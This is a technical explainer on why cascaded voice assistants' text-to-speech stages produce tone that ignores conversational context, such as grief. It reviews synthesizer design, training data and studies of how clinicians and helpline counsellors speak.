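# Context-blind prosody in cascaded voice assistants

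## How a voice assistant turns a written reply into speech

A voice assistant is a program that people talk to and that answers aloud. Many are cascaded pipelines with three parts: a speech recognizer turns the user's speech into text, a large language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech (TTS) program, or synthesizer, turns the reply into sound. This works well for booking a table or checking a balance, but less well in conversations where tone of voice matters. Every spoken sentence has some tone, and the synthesizer usually has only the text of the sentence to base it on. Such a synthesizer is context-blind, meaning that its output cannot depend on the rest of the conversation.

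### One turn, boundary by boundary

*Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of this kind, built at Salesforce, and its code is public. The user's browser sends audio to the server in 20-millisecond chunks of 640 bytes each. At this stage the audio still carries details of the voice such as a tremor or a held breath. A small detector treats the user's turn as over after 700 milliseconds of silence. The recognizer returns provisional transcripts while the user talks and a final one when the wording has settled. The language model receives only the final transcript, as a line of text.

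*Voice agent architecture*, a guide from the software company LiveKit (Hall, 2026), explains that the language model receives the conversation history and the developer's standing instructions along with that line. It uses these to produce a reply in tokens (words or fragments of words), roughly one every 34 milliseconds in the Salesforce build. A buffer collects the tokens into sentences and sends them to the synthesizer, which streams audio back to the browser. Like the language model, the synthesizer receives text, but it does not receive the conversation history.

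A developer has to send a commercial synthesizer little more than the text and a choice of voice. OpenAI's *Text to speech* guide lists the model, the text and the voice as the three key inputs. ElevenLabs' *Create speech with timing* reference lists a voice and a text as required. OpenAI's request also has an optional field for instructions about tone, and ElevenLabs accepts the text before or after the current piece, so that separately generated clips join smoothly. A developer can leave these optional fields empty and still get fluent speech, with no warning that anything is missing.

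One user might tell the assistant that her sister has died, then go quiet. Another might ask for a moment to choose a pizza topping. The language model could write the same reply to both: "I'm here. Take all the time you need." The synthesizer would then receive the same 37 characters each time. The words suit both moments, but a person would say them quite differently in each, without planning it.

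### What can differ when the words do not

The person would change the prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, timing, pauses and emphasis of speech. *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?* (Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) defines prosody as whatever is audible in speech apart from the features that distinguish one speech sound from another. Most of it is measurable. Pitch corresponds to fundamental frequency, or F0, the number of times per second that the vocal folds open and close, measured in hertz. Loudness corresponds to the strength of the signal, usually measured in decibels. Duration is the length of each sound or syllable, and pauses are the silences between words. Emphasis has no single measure, because speakers make a word stand out with some mixture of higher pitch, greater length and more force. Prosody also includes subtler properties, such as how breathy or rough a voice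 is.

Delivery is how a sentence is spoken, as opposed to its words. The example sounds patient with a low F0, a long "all" and a clear pause after "here". If it is spoken faster, without the pause and with a more variable F0, it can sound impatient.

Researchers often describe the emotion in a voice using two scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from calm to excited. Quiet grief is low on both. Panic is just as unpleasant but high in arousal, while contentment is pleasant and calm. The scales are coarse (anger and fear score similarly), but they distinguish two kinds of wrong tone, a voice that is too happy for the moment and one that is only too lively.

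### Inside the synthesizer

A modern synthesizer works much as a language model does, except that it predicts pieces of sound. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes one such system from the French company Mistral. The system depends on a codec, a program that compresses speech into tokens, which are numbers from a fixed list, and can rebuild the speech from them. Mistral's codec cuts speech into 80-millisecond frames and represents each frame with 37 tokens. One is a "semantic" token, which the designers trained to track the words. The other 36 are "acoustic" tokens, which hold the finer detail of the sound.

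The main network receives a reference clip followed by the text to be spoken. The clip is a 3- to 30-second recording of the voice to imitate, already converted to tokens. From these inputs, the main network predicts the semantic token of the first frame. A smaller network then generates the frame's acoustic tokens through flow matching, which starts with random noise and moves it towards suitable values in eight steps. The finished frame joins the input, and the main network predicts the next one. This repeats until the main network emits an end-of-audio marker, and the codec then turns the frames into a waveform. No separate module plans the prosody. Pauses are runs of near-silent frames, and drawn-out vowels take up more frames.

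Other systems vary the later stages. In *FlexiVoice* (2026), the flow-matching network produces a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency over time, and a program called a vocoder converts it into audio. *VoxServe* (2026) reports that two other synthesizers, CosyVoice 2 and Chatterbox, follow a similar sequence from speech tokens to flow matching to a vocoder.

The tone of the speech depends on which inputs the synthesizer accepts. FlexiVoice takes the text, the reference clip and a style instruction, which is a tag or short description of how to speak. Voxtral doesn't take a style instruction, so when Mistral's team wanted a particular emotion, they used a clip of the same speaker expressing it. They also tested Voxtral with a neutral clip and no emotion label, on sentences such as "This is the best day of my life!" Excluding ties, listeners preferred Voxtral to ElevenLabs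 v3 55.4% of the time and to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS 37.1% of the time. So synthesizers do pick up emotion from wording, some better than others. But in Mistral's internal listening tests, turning up one generation setting made the output follow the clip so closely that the emotion implied by the text no longer came through.

The wording of "This is the best day of my life!" conveys its mood, but the wording of "Take all the time you need" does not. However well a speech system reads text, it cannot tell from those words alone that the conversation was about a sister.

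A context-blind synthesizer can still produce audibly different speech from the same text, because generation involves chance. ElevenLabs lets developers fix a random seed but does not guarantee the same result even then. The synthesizer draws its audio from p(audio | text, voice), which is not conditioned on the conversation. The grieving user may therefore happen to get a gentler rendering than the pizza customer, but she is equally likely to get the brisker one.

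### Two losses

Each of the two text boundaries drops something, and the results are easy to confuse.

The transcript of a user's speech doesn't record how they spoke. *From Signal to Turn* (Mairittha, Sawanglok and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from a pilot system at AXONS, a company in Bangkok. A user who had hit the same error repeatedly asked, with heavy sarcasm, "Great, so you're telling me it failed again?" The assistant answered, "I'm glad to hear that! How else can I assist you?" Mairittha and colleagues attribute this reply to the loss of vocal cues in transcription. That probably explains most of the mistake, although the transcript included "failed again", and a better language model might have responded appropriately without hearing the tone.

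Yadavalli and colleagues measured how much information a transcript typically loses. They trained one set of classifiers on the sound of single sentences and another on the text, then compared how far each reduced the uncertainty about a label such as "sarcastic". This reduction is the mutual information, MI(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), where H(Y) is the initial uncertainty about the label Y and H(Y | X) is what remains once X, the sound or the text, is known. Their sarcasm data were 690 lines from television comedies, half of them sarcastic, so the initial uncertainty was one bit. The sound removed about 0.22 bits, of which about 0.20 were not available from the text. For emotion, too, sound carried more than ten times as much information as text. It carried only 2.4 times as much about whether a sentence was a question, which English grammar usually marks.

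Those ratios probably overstate what an assistant loses, because its language model sees earlier turns as well as the current sentence and is far stronger than the GPT-2 models used for text in the experiment. But a plain transcript still leaves out the vocal cues themselves. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) lists the usual cues for sarcasm as slower speech, flattened or raised pitch, and a change in voice quality.

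The synthesizer receives the text of the reply without the situation it answers. "Context-blind prosody" refers to this second loss, which can occur even when the first has done no harm. The grieving user said in plain words that her sister had died. The recognizer transcribed every word correctly, the language model had them in its input, and the reply was apt. The problem started only when the reply's 37 characters went to the synthesizer on their own.

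A cascade can therefore pass information about the user's tone to the language model and still give the synthesizer only the text of the reply. In *ChipChat* (2025), for example, the language model writes down the user's emotion, then an emotion for the assistant, and then the reply. Only the reply streams to the synthesizer, while the emotions are shown on a screen. *X-Talk* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a modular framework, handles the two directions separately. Some components analyse the user's voice and surroundings for the language model, and a different mechanism lets the language model change the emotion of the synthesizer's output.

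Mairittha and colleagues call both losses "Expressive Flattening", which is understandable because in either case the user hears an assistant that has misjudged the moment. Someone fixing the assistant can quickly tell the two losses apart by reading the written log. "I'm glad to hear that!" is visibly wrong there, but "Take all the time you need" looks fine, so a reviewer who reads only transcripts won't find the fault.

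### Why builders keep the cascade

Speech-native models take in audio and produce audio without a separate text-fed synthesizer, so they avoid this handover. *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026) says recent production systems are moving towards them. Builders who stay with cascades do so largely for control. OpenAI's *Voice agents* guide, which covers both designs, recommends the cascade to developers who want to run policy checks on the text and generate speech only after an answer is approved. Such checks matter for an assistant that may talk to someone in crisis. Separate parts are also easier to fix and replace. The AXONS team could give the recognizer its own product terms, but found no way to do so in the closed speech-native model it tried. *LTS-VoiceAgent* (2026) says cascades remain dominant where strong reasoning matters, because a builder can use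 the best available model for each job. The Salesforce team wanted to run everything on its own machines and, in March 2026, found no speech-native model that could do so at conversational speed. Cost and delay also affect the choice, but how the two designs compare depends on the models used.

### Speaking before the reply is finished

Users in the AXONS tests often asked "Are you still there?" after three seconds of silence. To shorten the wait, builders use streaming, in which each stage starts work on whatever the previous stage has produced so far. Qiu and colleagues calculate that if every stage waits for the previous one to finish, 400 milliseconds of recognition, 800 of writing and 400 of synthesis add up to 1,600 before the user hears anything. If the synthesizer starts on the first sentence while the language model is still writing the second, the total is about 400 + 300 + 200,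 or 900. They also report a measured time of 755 milliseconds, but that figure leaves out recognition, since its three listed components (296 until the first token, 143 until the first sentence was complete, 316 for synthesis) add up to the full 755.

Text usually goes to the synthesizer one sentence at a time. With only half a phrase, the synthesizer lacks the words that show where the phrase is going, and the speech comes out choppy. In Thai, which puts no spaces between words, Mairittha and colleagues warn that a careless cut can split a word and spoil its tones. Waiting for longer pieces brings back the delay. Pipecat, a widely used open-source toolkit, sends whole sentences by default and offers single tokens as a faster option, according to its *Text to Speech* documentation. Deepgram's *TTS text chunking* page gives a rule for splitting text wherever a full stop, question mark or exclamation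 mark comes before a space.

Under that rule the example goes out in two pieces, so the synthesizer gets "I'm here." first and may start speaking before the language model has written the rest. The Salesforce buffer would probably keep the two sentences together, but only because "I'm here." has nine characters and the buffer holds back anything shorter than ten.

Some systems reduce the effect of splitting a reply into pieces. ChipChat clears the synthesizer's working memory at each new sentence but starts every sentence from the same stretch of audio, to keep the voice and style consistent. Qwen3-TTS, according to *VoxServe*, accepts text tokens as they arrive, and Deepgram's newer Flux synthesizer itself determines where to divide the stream. VideoSDK, another toolkit for building voice assistants, goes furthest. By default, its plugin for OpenAI's synthesizer waits for the entire reply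 and sends it in one request, because prosody then carries over better from sentence to sentence. The synthesizer would still receive the same request for the pizza customer and the grieving user, since the whole reply is the same 37 characters.

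## Why a synthesizer that sees one sentence guesses the tone

A single sentence has many acceptable deliveries, which speech researchers call the one-to-many problem. A synthesizer that sees only the sentence can choose a tone only from what was common in its training recordings, and sounding more natural would not change this. In *Crossing the uncanny valley of conversational voice*, which introduces a speech model from the company Sesame, Iribe and Kumar (2025) point out that only some of those deliveries suit a given setting, and that without the conversation a model lacks the information to choose the best one.

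### An average over missing contexts

When people say a sentence in a particular situation, some deliveries are more likely than others. The distribution p(prosody | text, context) gives the probability of each delivery, given both the words and the situation. A good voice for conversation would follow it. But most synthesizers learn from pairs of text and audio with no record of the situation, so they can learn only p(prosody | text). The two are related by a weighted sum:

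p(prosody | text) = Σ p(prosody | text, context) × p(context | text)

The sum is over every context in which the sentence occurs in the training data, and p(context | text) is the fraction of the sentence's occurrences that are in that context.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A larger network trained on more recordings gets closer to p(prosody | text), which is still a blend. The weights in that blend come from the training data, not from where the assistant is used. At a bereavement charity, nearly everyone who hears "Take all the time you need" may be distressed. If the sentence came mostly from relaxed scenes in the recordings, the synthesizer will still tend towards a relaxed delivery.

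### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose speakers in the training data say a sentence at an average F0 of 240 Hz in cheerful contexts and 180 Hz in sad ones, and 80% of the examples are cheerful.

One common way to train a model is to penalise the square of its error. The best single prediction m then minimises 0.8(240 − m)² + 0.2(180 − m)². Setting the derivative to zero gives the mean, m = 0.8 × 240 + 0.2 × 180 = 228 Hz, a pitch that nobody in the data used. It is less than one semitone (the step between neighbouring piano keys) below the cheerful version but 12 × log₂(228/180), or about 4 semitones, above the sad one, so the grieving user hears a much larger error than the cheerful user. Penalising the absolute error instead makes the median the best prediction, and the median here is 240 Hz, the pitch of the cheerful version.

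A model that samples will instead draw one delivery at random, in proportion to how often each occurred, so it speaks at 240 Hz four times in five and at 180 Hz the rest of the time. Each result sounds like something a person might say. In a sad conversation, though, four out of five are cheerful, and their pitch is too high by the full 5 semitones.

Overall accuracy can hide this. If the assistant's conversations have the same 80:20 mix as the training data, the sampling model picks the wrong tone in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of cases, while a voice that is always cheerful is wrong in only 20%. A developer who compared only these error rates would choose the cheerful voice, even though it never suits a sad conversation. Lowering the sampling model's temperature, a setting that makes likely outputs likelier, also pushes it toward always sounding cheerful. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability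 and rescales the results to add up to one, which raises the cheerful share from 80% to 94%.

### Flat voices and varied voices

The averaging in the example is a real fault of older neural synthesizers. Hodari, Watts and King (2019), in *Using generative modelling to produce varied intonation for speech synthesis*, call the result "average prosody", which is flatter and duller than human speech. They trained several models on 6.5 hours of children's stories read expressively by one British woman. Each model predicted only F0, while timing and the other properties of the sound came from real recordings.

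One model minimised squared error in the usual way. Another, a variational autoencoder, learned to represent each sentence's intonation as a point in a 16-dimensional space, with typical intonation near the centre and unusual intonation further out. Each random point chosen far from the centre produced a different rendition. Thirty listeners compared the systems on 32 sentences. They heard clearly more variation from the autoencoder's outlying points than from the squared-error model, and the two did not differ significantly in naturalness. Stretching the squared-error model's pitch movements threefold also added variation but made the speech much less natural.

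Predicting the pitch first and then generating the sound from it does not remove the difficulty. *Comparing normalizing flows and diffusion models for prosody and acoustic modelling* (2023) describes this approach, in which a model trains with the true pitch and duration of each recording as extra inputs. When the model is in use, there is no recording, so a separate predictor has to supply these values. The paper warns that this predictor can itself produce average prosody.

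Many current synthesizers, including Voxtral, sample their output, and the variation is easy to hear. *Evaluating Text-to-Speech Synthesis from a Large Discrete Token-based Speech Language Model* (2024) found that one of them, Bark, varied widely in pitch and speaking rate when given the same sentence repeatedly.

Sampling makes a voice less monotonous, but it doesn't make the tone fit the context any better. Hodari and colleagues said they wanted random but acceptable renditions of isolated sentences, and suggested that a dialogue system could later supply the context for choosing among them. Their listeners heard each sentence on its own, so they could rate a cheerful rendition of a line from a sad scene as completely natural.

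### A fresh guess for each sentence

Streaming usually sends text one sentence at a time, so a sampling synthesizer may choose a tone several times in one reply. In the invented example, four sentences sampled separately all have the same tone with probability 0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴, or about 41%, so most replies would switch between cheerful and sad partway through. All four sentences would be sad in about one reply in 625.

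In practice, the voice is steadier because the same reference clip or preset voice shapes every sentence, but inconsistency is still well known in longer texts. According to *MagpieTTS-LF* (2026), systems still default to synthesizing sentences separately and joining them. *Long-Context Speech Synthesis with Context-Aware Memory* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that this makes the style and even the character of the voice inconsistent. *Prosodic Boundary-Aware Streaming Generation for LLM-Based TTS with Streaming Text Input* (2026) measures one aspect of the problem, emotional consistency, on long texts. A method that moved through the text in windows, without markers for phrase boundaries or a view of the words ahead, scored 0.857, while the paper's own method, which had both, scored 0.912.

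Some of the lost prosody depends on a sentence's position in its paragraph. In *ParaTTS*, Xue, Soong and colleagues (2022) analysed about four hours of fairy tales read by a Chinese woman. Within a paragraph, each sentence was on average 0.37 decibels quieter than the one before, and loudness rose again by almost 1 decibel at the start of a new paragraph. Speech was fastest in the middle of a paragraph. These differences are small, but a synthesizer that receives only one sentence cannot reproduce them, because its input doesn't show where the sentence falls in the paragraph.

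ParaTTS gives the synthesizer that information. While training on one sentence, it also processes the whole paragraph's text, pitch, loudness and timing. A simple code marks the sentence as first, middle or last. In use, the system predicts the paragraph's prosody from the text. In a test with twenty listeners, the version with paragraph text and prosody was preferred over a similar synthesizer without these additions by 30 percentage points. Adding the position code widened the margin by another 4.

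Most of the measurable gain was in the pauses. The typical error in pause length between sentences fell from 0.50 to 0.42 in the full system, and to 0.38 without the position code. The correlation between synthetic and recorded pitch hardly changed, rising from 0.71 to 0.72. This is good evidence that neighbouring sentences help a synthesizer with pacing, but much weaker evidence about emotion, because the stories came from one reader in a fairly uniform style and the neighbouring sentences were all part of the same narration. A voice assistant's reply, by contrast, may be only two sentences long, and the important context is often what the user said before it.

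### Where the default style comes from

If the text leaves the tone open, the synthesizer uses a default style. Audiobooks are one source of this style, because they provide thousands of hours of clean speech with matching text. In *Computational Narrative Understanding for Expressive Text-to-Speech*, Michel, Epure and Cerisara (2025) sampled 120,000 segments from LibriHeavy, a large collection of audiobooks read by volunteers, and found that 75% were narration with no character speaking. Segments with more quotations tended to have more variable pitch, although the correlation was modest (0.22).

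Michel and colleagues argue that audiobooks are more expressive in their dialogue than their reputation suggests. They built LibriQuote, a dataset that separates dialogue from narration. Its training portion has 12,723 hours of narration and 5,359 hours of quotations, from 2,991 works of fiction and more than 3,300 readers. Narration makes up 70% of the hours but only 52% of the clips, because quotations are shorter.

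An automatic emotion classifier labelled the quotations in LibriQuote's test set, a piece of nearby narration for each, and ordinary LibriHeavy segments:

| Label | Quotations | Narration | LibriHeavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 66.9% | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| Sad | 13.6% | 9.3% | 4.6% |
| Happy | 8.4% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Angry | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Surprised | 4.5% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

If a synthesizer were trained on LibriHeavy alone, nine out of ten of its training clips would have a neutral delivery. Even in dialogue, where readers act out characters, two thirds of the clips were neutral.

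Newer systems learn from much more than audiobooks. Sesame used about a million hours of publicly available audio. *Emilia2* (2026), an open dataset of 229,000 hours, includes podcasts, livestreams, interviews and public talks, and about a fifth of it is film and television commentary. Much of this is livelier than an audiobook, and some of it is spontaneous. But it is largely speech for an audience, and people rarely speak to an audience the way they would to a grieving friend.

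A company that wants a particular voice also hires an actor, and its casting choices affect the default tone. In describing how it built Siri's voices for iOS 10 and 11, Apple says it looks for a voice that is pleasant, intelligible and suited to Siri's personality. The actors recorded 10 to 20 hours of scripts, including audiobooks, navigation instructions and jokes. That generation of Siri cut the recordings into pieces smaller than a syllable and rejoined them, so the actor's manner in the studio directly limited the tones available later.

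OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) describes something similar. The company and its casting directors wanted voices that were approachable, warm, engaging and charismatic, and chose five actors from more than 400 submissions. The audition scripts included travel plans, chats about the user's day and questions about mindfulness. Warmth would suit a bereaved user well enough, but charisma might not, and none of the topics that OpenAI mentions would show how an actor handles bad news.

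Developers then tune the model. Iribe and Kumar say that Sesame optimised its demonstration voices for "friendliness and expressivity". Developers have a commercial reason to do this. The Max Planck Society's *How attractive do AI voices sound?* (2025) reports that listeners rated cheerful voices more positively than sad or angry ones, whether the voice was human or synthetic. A company that chooses its default voice by asking people which clip they like best, without the context of a conversation, will probably end up with a cheerful one.

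Tuning can also flatten a voice. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward a synthesizer for speech that a recognizer could transcribe accurately. The resulting version had the fewest transcription errors of any tested, but its pitch varied less, approaching a monotone, and listeners found it unnatural. Clear, even speech is easy to transcribe, so the reward did nothing to preserve expression.

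### When the words are enough

One reasonable objection is that many sentences reveal their own emotion, so a synthesizer needs no other context to read them well. *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (2025) includes "I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!", which names the feeling, and "I can't stop smiling after our date last night", which only implies it. Most people would read either one aloud in roughly the right tone without further information.

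When nearly all occurrences of a sentence come from one kind of context, p(context | text) in the formula is close to one for that context, and the blend contains little else. Suppose "I'm so sorry about your sister" is sad in 99% of cases. With the same invented pitches as before, the averaging model would speak it at 180.6 Hz, almost exactly the right pitch, and the sampling model would get the tone wrong only 1% of the time.

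In a difficult conversation, an assistant also often says things like "I'm here", "Okay" and "Do you want to tell me more?", which could fit almost any mood. The gap between sound and text that Yadavalli and colleagues measured for emotion suggests that such cases are common, though probably less common than the size of the gap implies.

A sentence's wording can suggest the wrong tone. Michel and colleagues give the example of a character who says "It's so good!" The exclamation mark suggests a loud, excited voice, but the narrator adds that he whispered it softly. An assistant could have the same problem when it says "What a lovely photo of her" to a grieving user, because the sentence seems cheerful on its own.

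LibriQuote makes it possible to measure how well a synthesizer can infer tone from the words alone. Michel and colleagues used a language model to find the verbs and adverbs with which narrators describe speech, such as "whispered" and "softly". They then built a smaller training set of 378,000 quotations with expressive descriptions, and a test set of 201 quotations with an adverb attached. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the audio and the surrounding passage, and had it rate from 1 to 5 how well each delivery fitted the passage. It also compared each synthetic clip with the human reader's version, with a tie counting as half a win.

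| System | Fit with passage | Wins against human reader | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 3.55 | – | 6.5% |
| SparkTTS, as released | 2.94 | 38% | 4.8% |
| SparkTTS, further trained on expressive quotations | 2.97 | 41% | 4.6% |
| SparkTTS design, trained from scratch on quotations | 3.09 | 38% | 9.5% |
| The same, with surrounding text as input | 3.15 | 35% | 8.2% |
| SparkTTS design, trained from scratch on quotations and narration | 3.30 | 37% | 5.1% |
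| F5-TTS, as released | 2.95 | 31% | 6.9% |
| F5-TTS, further trained on expressive quotations | 3.33 | 26% | 6.6% |
| IndexTTS2, emotion predicted from the sentence | 3.33 | 46% | 5.2% |
| IndexTTS2, emotion predicted from the passage | 3.45 | 54% | 5.4% |

Training on expressive data barely changed SparkTTS, which predicts sound tokens one after another, but raised the score of F5-TTS, which uses flow matching, by almost 0.4. That gain is uncertain, because F5-TTS won fewer direct comparisons with the human readers after the extra training than before. Adding 12,723 hours of mostly neutral narration to the quotations improved the version of SparkTTS trained from scratch. So a large share of neutral speech in the training data does not by itself make a synthesizer less expressive, at least when the alternative is much less data.

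IndexTTS2 is the most useful case for the objection. It predicts a mixture of seven emotions from a piece of text, normally the sentence to be spoken, and then speaks to match. With only the sentence, it scored 3.33, well above the released versions of the other systems and not far below the human readers. When Michel and colleagues gave the emotion predictor the surrounding passage instead, the score rose to 3.45. That difference is smaller than the margin of error on either score (about 0.2), so most of the system's advantage came from reading the sentence well, and the passage added at most a little on average.

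The average doesn't show how the failures changed. Michel and colleagues noticed that IndexTTS2 sometimes spoke with a strong emotion completely different from the one the passage called for. To measure how often this happened, they had a second Gemini model read the judge's written explanations and classify each clip as a success, as having too little emotion, or as having a wrong or opposite emotion. IndexTTS2 had more successes than the other synthesizers but also the most wrong or opposite emotions. With the passage as input, the share of wrong or opposite emotions fell considerably.

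One model classified another model's comments to produce these categories, so they are weaker evidence than a listening test. But the pattern makes sense, because a wrong guess about tone is more conspicuous from an expressive synthesizer than from a flat one, which just sounds dull. For someone building an assistant for crisis conversations, reducing the number of cheerful-sounding replies to people in distress may matter more than a small gain in the average score.

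### Is the default voice cheerful?

The audiobook clips in LibriQuote were overwhelmingly neutral, and in all three groups the classifier found more sad clips than happy ones. Some of the "sad" labels may reflect slow, quiet reading, but there is no sign of the cheerful default that the worked example assumed and that people often complain about in assistants. A neutral reading style can still be wrong for a grieving user, because it sounds indifferent.

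There are few direct measurements of commercial voices. *Differences in Gradient Emotion Perception* (Cohn, Raveh and colleagues, 2020) tested the default American voice of Amazon's Alexa on 15 sentences that a separate group had rated as almost exactly neutral on paper. Then 99 listeners rated the spoken versions for valence and arousal on scales from 0 to 100. Alexa averaged 55.3 for valence, where 50 is neutral, and 33.3 for arousal, where low numbers mean calm. A woman reading the same sentences scored about 3 points lower for valence and almost the same for arousal.

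Alexa therefore sounded slightly pleasant and distinctly calm, which is closer to contentment than cheerfulness. Even the 3-point difference may not come entirely from the sound. The listeners knew which voice was Alexa's, and those who thought it more humanlike also rated it more positive.

More recently, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) made test recordings for *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* with 55 preset English voices from a commercial synthesizer, Doubao TTS 2.0. With an instruction to sound calm and neutral, the voices averaged 0.494 for valence on an automatic recognizer's scale of roughly 0 to 1, and a second recognizer gave "neutral" an average probability of 77%. Neither result suggests a bright tone, but because of the instruction, these recordings don't show how the voices sound by default. The valence measure was also insensitive. It rose only to 0.499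 with an instruction to sound strongly frustrated, although human listeners labelled 56% of a sample of those clips as frustrated, compared with 25% of the neutral ones.

No published study appears to have measured how positive or negative current assistants' default voices sound when speaking the kind of reply a grieving user would hear. Iribe and Kumar describe today's assistants as neutral and emotionally flat, but they were introducing a competing product. The available evidence suggests a neutral or mildly pleasant default, but builders should test their chosen voice for cheerfulness, especially if the vendor has tuned it to be friendly.

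A neutral default makes the mismatch smaller but no less frequent. If the common delivery in the invented example is a neutral 210 Hz instead of a cheerful 240 Hz, the averaging model produces the sentence at 204 Hz, which is about 2 semitones too high for the sad case instead of 4. When the sad delivery is correct, the sampling model still produces the wrong one four times in five.

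## What tone a sad or crisis conversation calls for

Builders have to decide what tone suits a grieving user before they can test whether a voice has it. Most of the evidence comes from people who have sad or crisis conversations for a living, mainly cancer doctors and helpline counsellors. Experiments with synthetic voices are fewer and rarely involve grief or crisis, so builders have to infer much of the right tone from human speech.

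### How clinicians speak when the news is bad

McHenry, Parker and colleagues (2011), in *Voice analysis during bad news discussion in oncology*, measured the voices of 12 cancer clinicians in real consultations. They compared bad news, such as a confirmed diagnosis or the end of treatment options, with neutral talk about test results and scheduling, using at least 30 seconds of each. On average, the clinicians slowed from 196 words per minute to 164, a drop of about 16%, and their pitch (F0) fell by just over one semitone. Ten of the twelve slowed down (the paper's text implies eleven, but its table shows ten) and eight lowered their pitch, while one woman spoke faster and higher.

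One semitone is far less than the five-semitone difference between the cheerful and sad deliveries in the invented example. A builder who lowered a voice by five semitones for every sad conversation would go further than these clinicians did.

To find out how the change sounded, McHenry and colleagues filtered the recordings to hide the words but keep the melody and pace, and set them all to the same loudness. Then 27 graduate students rated the clips from 1 to 7. The bad-news clips scored higher than the neutral ones for caring (3.66 against 3.42) and competence (4.2 against 4.0). They also scored higher for sympathy (3.8 against 3.5), though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The gains are small, but they suggest that a clinician can sound more caring without sounding less competent.

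Results varied a lot around these averages, and the students heard no reliable difference for half the clinicians. The woman whose ratings for caring and sympathy improved most clearly had slowed from 249 to 143 words per minute without changing her pitch. Another woman barely changed her speed or pitch but still sounded more caring, perhaps because of pauses, intonation or longer vowels, which the team did not measure. Slowing down therefore looks like a better first adjustment than lowering the pitch, though neither guarantees a caring voice. The raters were students of voice disorders, not patients, and some of the clinicians may have spoken differently because they were under stress.

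### Voices on a suicide helpline

Sanjeewa, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Empathy*, studied 57 calls to an Australian suicide helpline, all answered by women. Two raters with helpline experience scored segments of the counsellors' speech for empathy, and the team used statistical models to look for vocal features that predicted the scores. They concluded that quieter, clearer and more stable voices sounded more empathic. In the fitted curves, however, empathy was lowest at medium loudness, so lowering the volume a little would not necessarily help.

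The voice alone predicted empathy poorly. The best model had an area under the curve of 0.617, so it would rank a random high-empathy sample above a random low-empathy one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another model classified 75% of samples correctly, but always choosing the more common label would have been right for about 77% of the segments. The paper also contradicts itself about which label was more common, counting 497 segments as low-empathy in one place and as high-empathy in another, which leaves some doubt about the direction of the effects.

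Callers were less distressed at the end of calls in which the raters judged the counsellor more empathic. The correlations were −0.41 and −0.44 on two empathy scales, and weaker and not significant on a third. But the same raters judged both empathy and distress. They also heard the counsellors' words, not just their voices, so the result supports empathy in general more than any particular way of speaking.

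### Leaving silence

Pauses between turns may matter as much as the sound of the voice. *Silence in Conversations About Advancing Pediatric Cancer* describes an oncologist who sat quietly for 8 seconds while a parent cried, said "I'm sorry", then stayed silent for another 37 seconds. Breast-cancer patients interviewed for *Tailoring communications to the evolving needs of patients* also thought a moment of silence could express a doctor's empathy.

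An assistant cannot simply copy this, because the parent could see that the doctor was still there, while the AXONS users soon began to wonder whether the assistant was. But with a turn detector as quick as the Salesforce one, the assistant could start talking while someone is trying not to cry. It would be sensible for the assistant to say something short, such as "I'm here. Take all the time you need", and then wait much longer than usual before speaking again. The turn detector has to allow that wait, because changing the synthesizer won't stop it from interrupting.

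### A synthetic voice modelled on caregivers

The most relevant test of a synthetic voice is *Emotional Speech Synthesis for Companion Robot to Imitate Professional Caregiver Speech* (Homma, Sun and colleagues, 2021), from Hitachi and the University of Tsukuba. The researchers asked 20 caregivers to speak to a doll as they would to an elderly resident at different times of day. Software scored their voices on six emotional scales, including pleasantness and arousal. The caregivers sounded softer in the middle of the night than during the day, and softer when the imagined resident said something negative.

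The team used the average scores of 15 of the women to set the emotion of a Japanese synthesizer. Twenty people over 70 then heard a robot speak with these settings and with settings that stayed the same all day. The night-time sentence was "Are you okay? Can't you sleep?", addressed to the resident by name. Listeners said that the caregiver-like version made them feel calmer and more comfortable. On average they preferred it, and it sounded no less natural to them.

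This shows that listeners can welcome a softened synthetic voice, at least when the problem is sleeplessness. But four of the twenty preferred the fixed voice at night. Some participants thought the soft version sounded as if "the robot was mumbling in the dark" and found it depressing. Others said the fixed voice was kinder because its tone was consistent.

### Match the user's mood or stay steady?

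Those complaints point to a problem with copying a sad user's tone. McHenry and colleagues note that a slower, lower voice is also typical of sadness, so the changes that make a voice sound caring can make it sound miserable if taken too far. The caregivers' night-time voices scored lower for pleasantness as well as arousal, which may be why some listeners found the imitation gloomy.

Research on therapists gives mixed support for mirroring. *Long-term music instruction is partially associated with the development of socioemotional skills* cites work by Imel and colleagues in which therapist and client matched more closely in vocal pitch when the therapist was more empathic. *The Self and Its Intersubjective Synchrony in Psychotherapy*, a systematic review, describes less encouraging results. In one study, patients reported a weaker relationship with the therapist when therapist-led pitch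 matching was stronger, and depressive symptoms were higher when therapists followed shifts in the patient's pitch. In another, on social anxiety, symptoms were more severe when matching was closer.

These findings are all correlations, and therapists may match a patient's pitch more closely when the patient is doing badly. Matching someone's pitch is also different from adopting their mood, because two voices can rise and fall together while one of them stays calm.

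Other evidence favours staying steady. In *EMPATH*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label emotions in 2,478 text conversations about grief between Black texters and volunteers at Crisis Text Line, an American charity. The most common label was "hopeless" for texters' messages (25%) and "hopeful" for volunteers' (46%). Another 21% of volunteers' messages were labelled "hopeless", often perhaps because the volunteers were reflecting the texter's feelings back. Although these conversations had no audio, they show trained helpers acknowledging distress but more often expressing hope.

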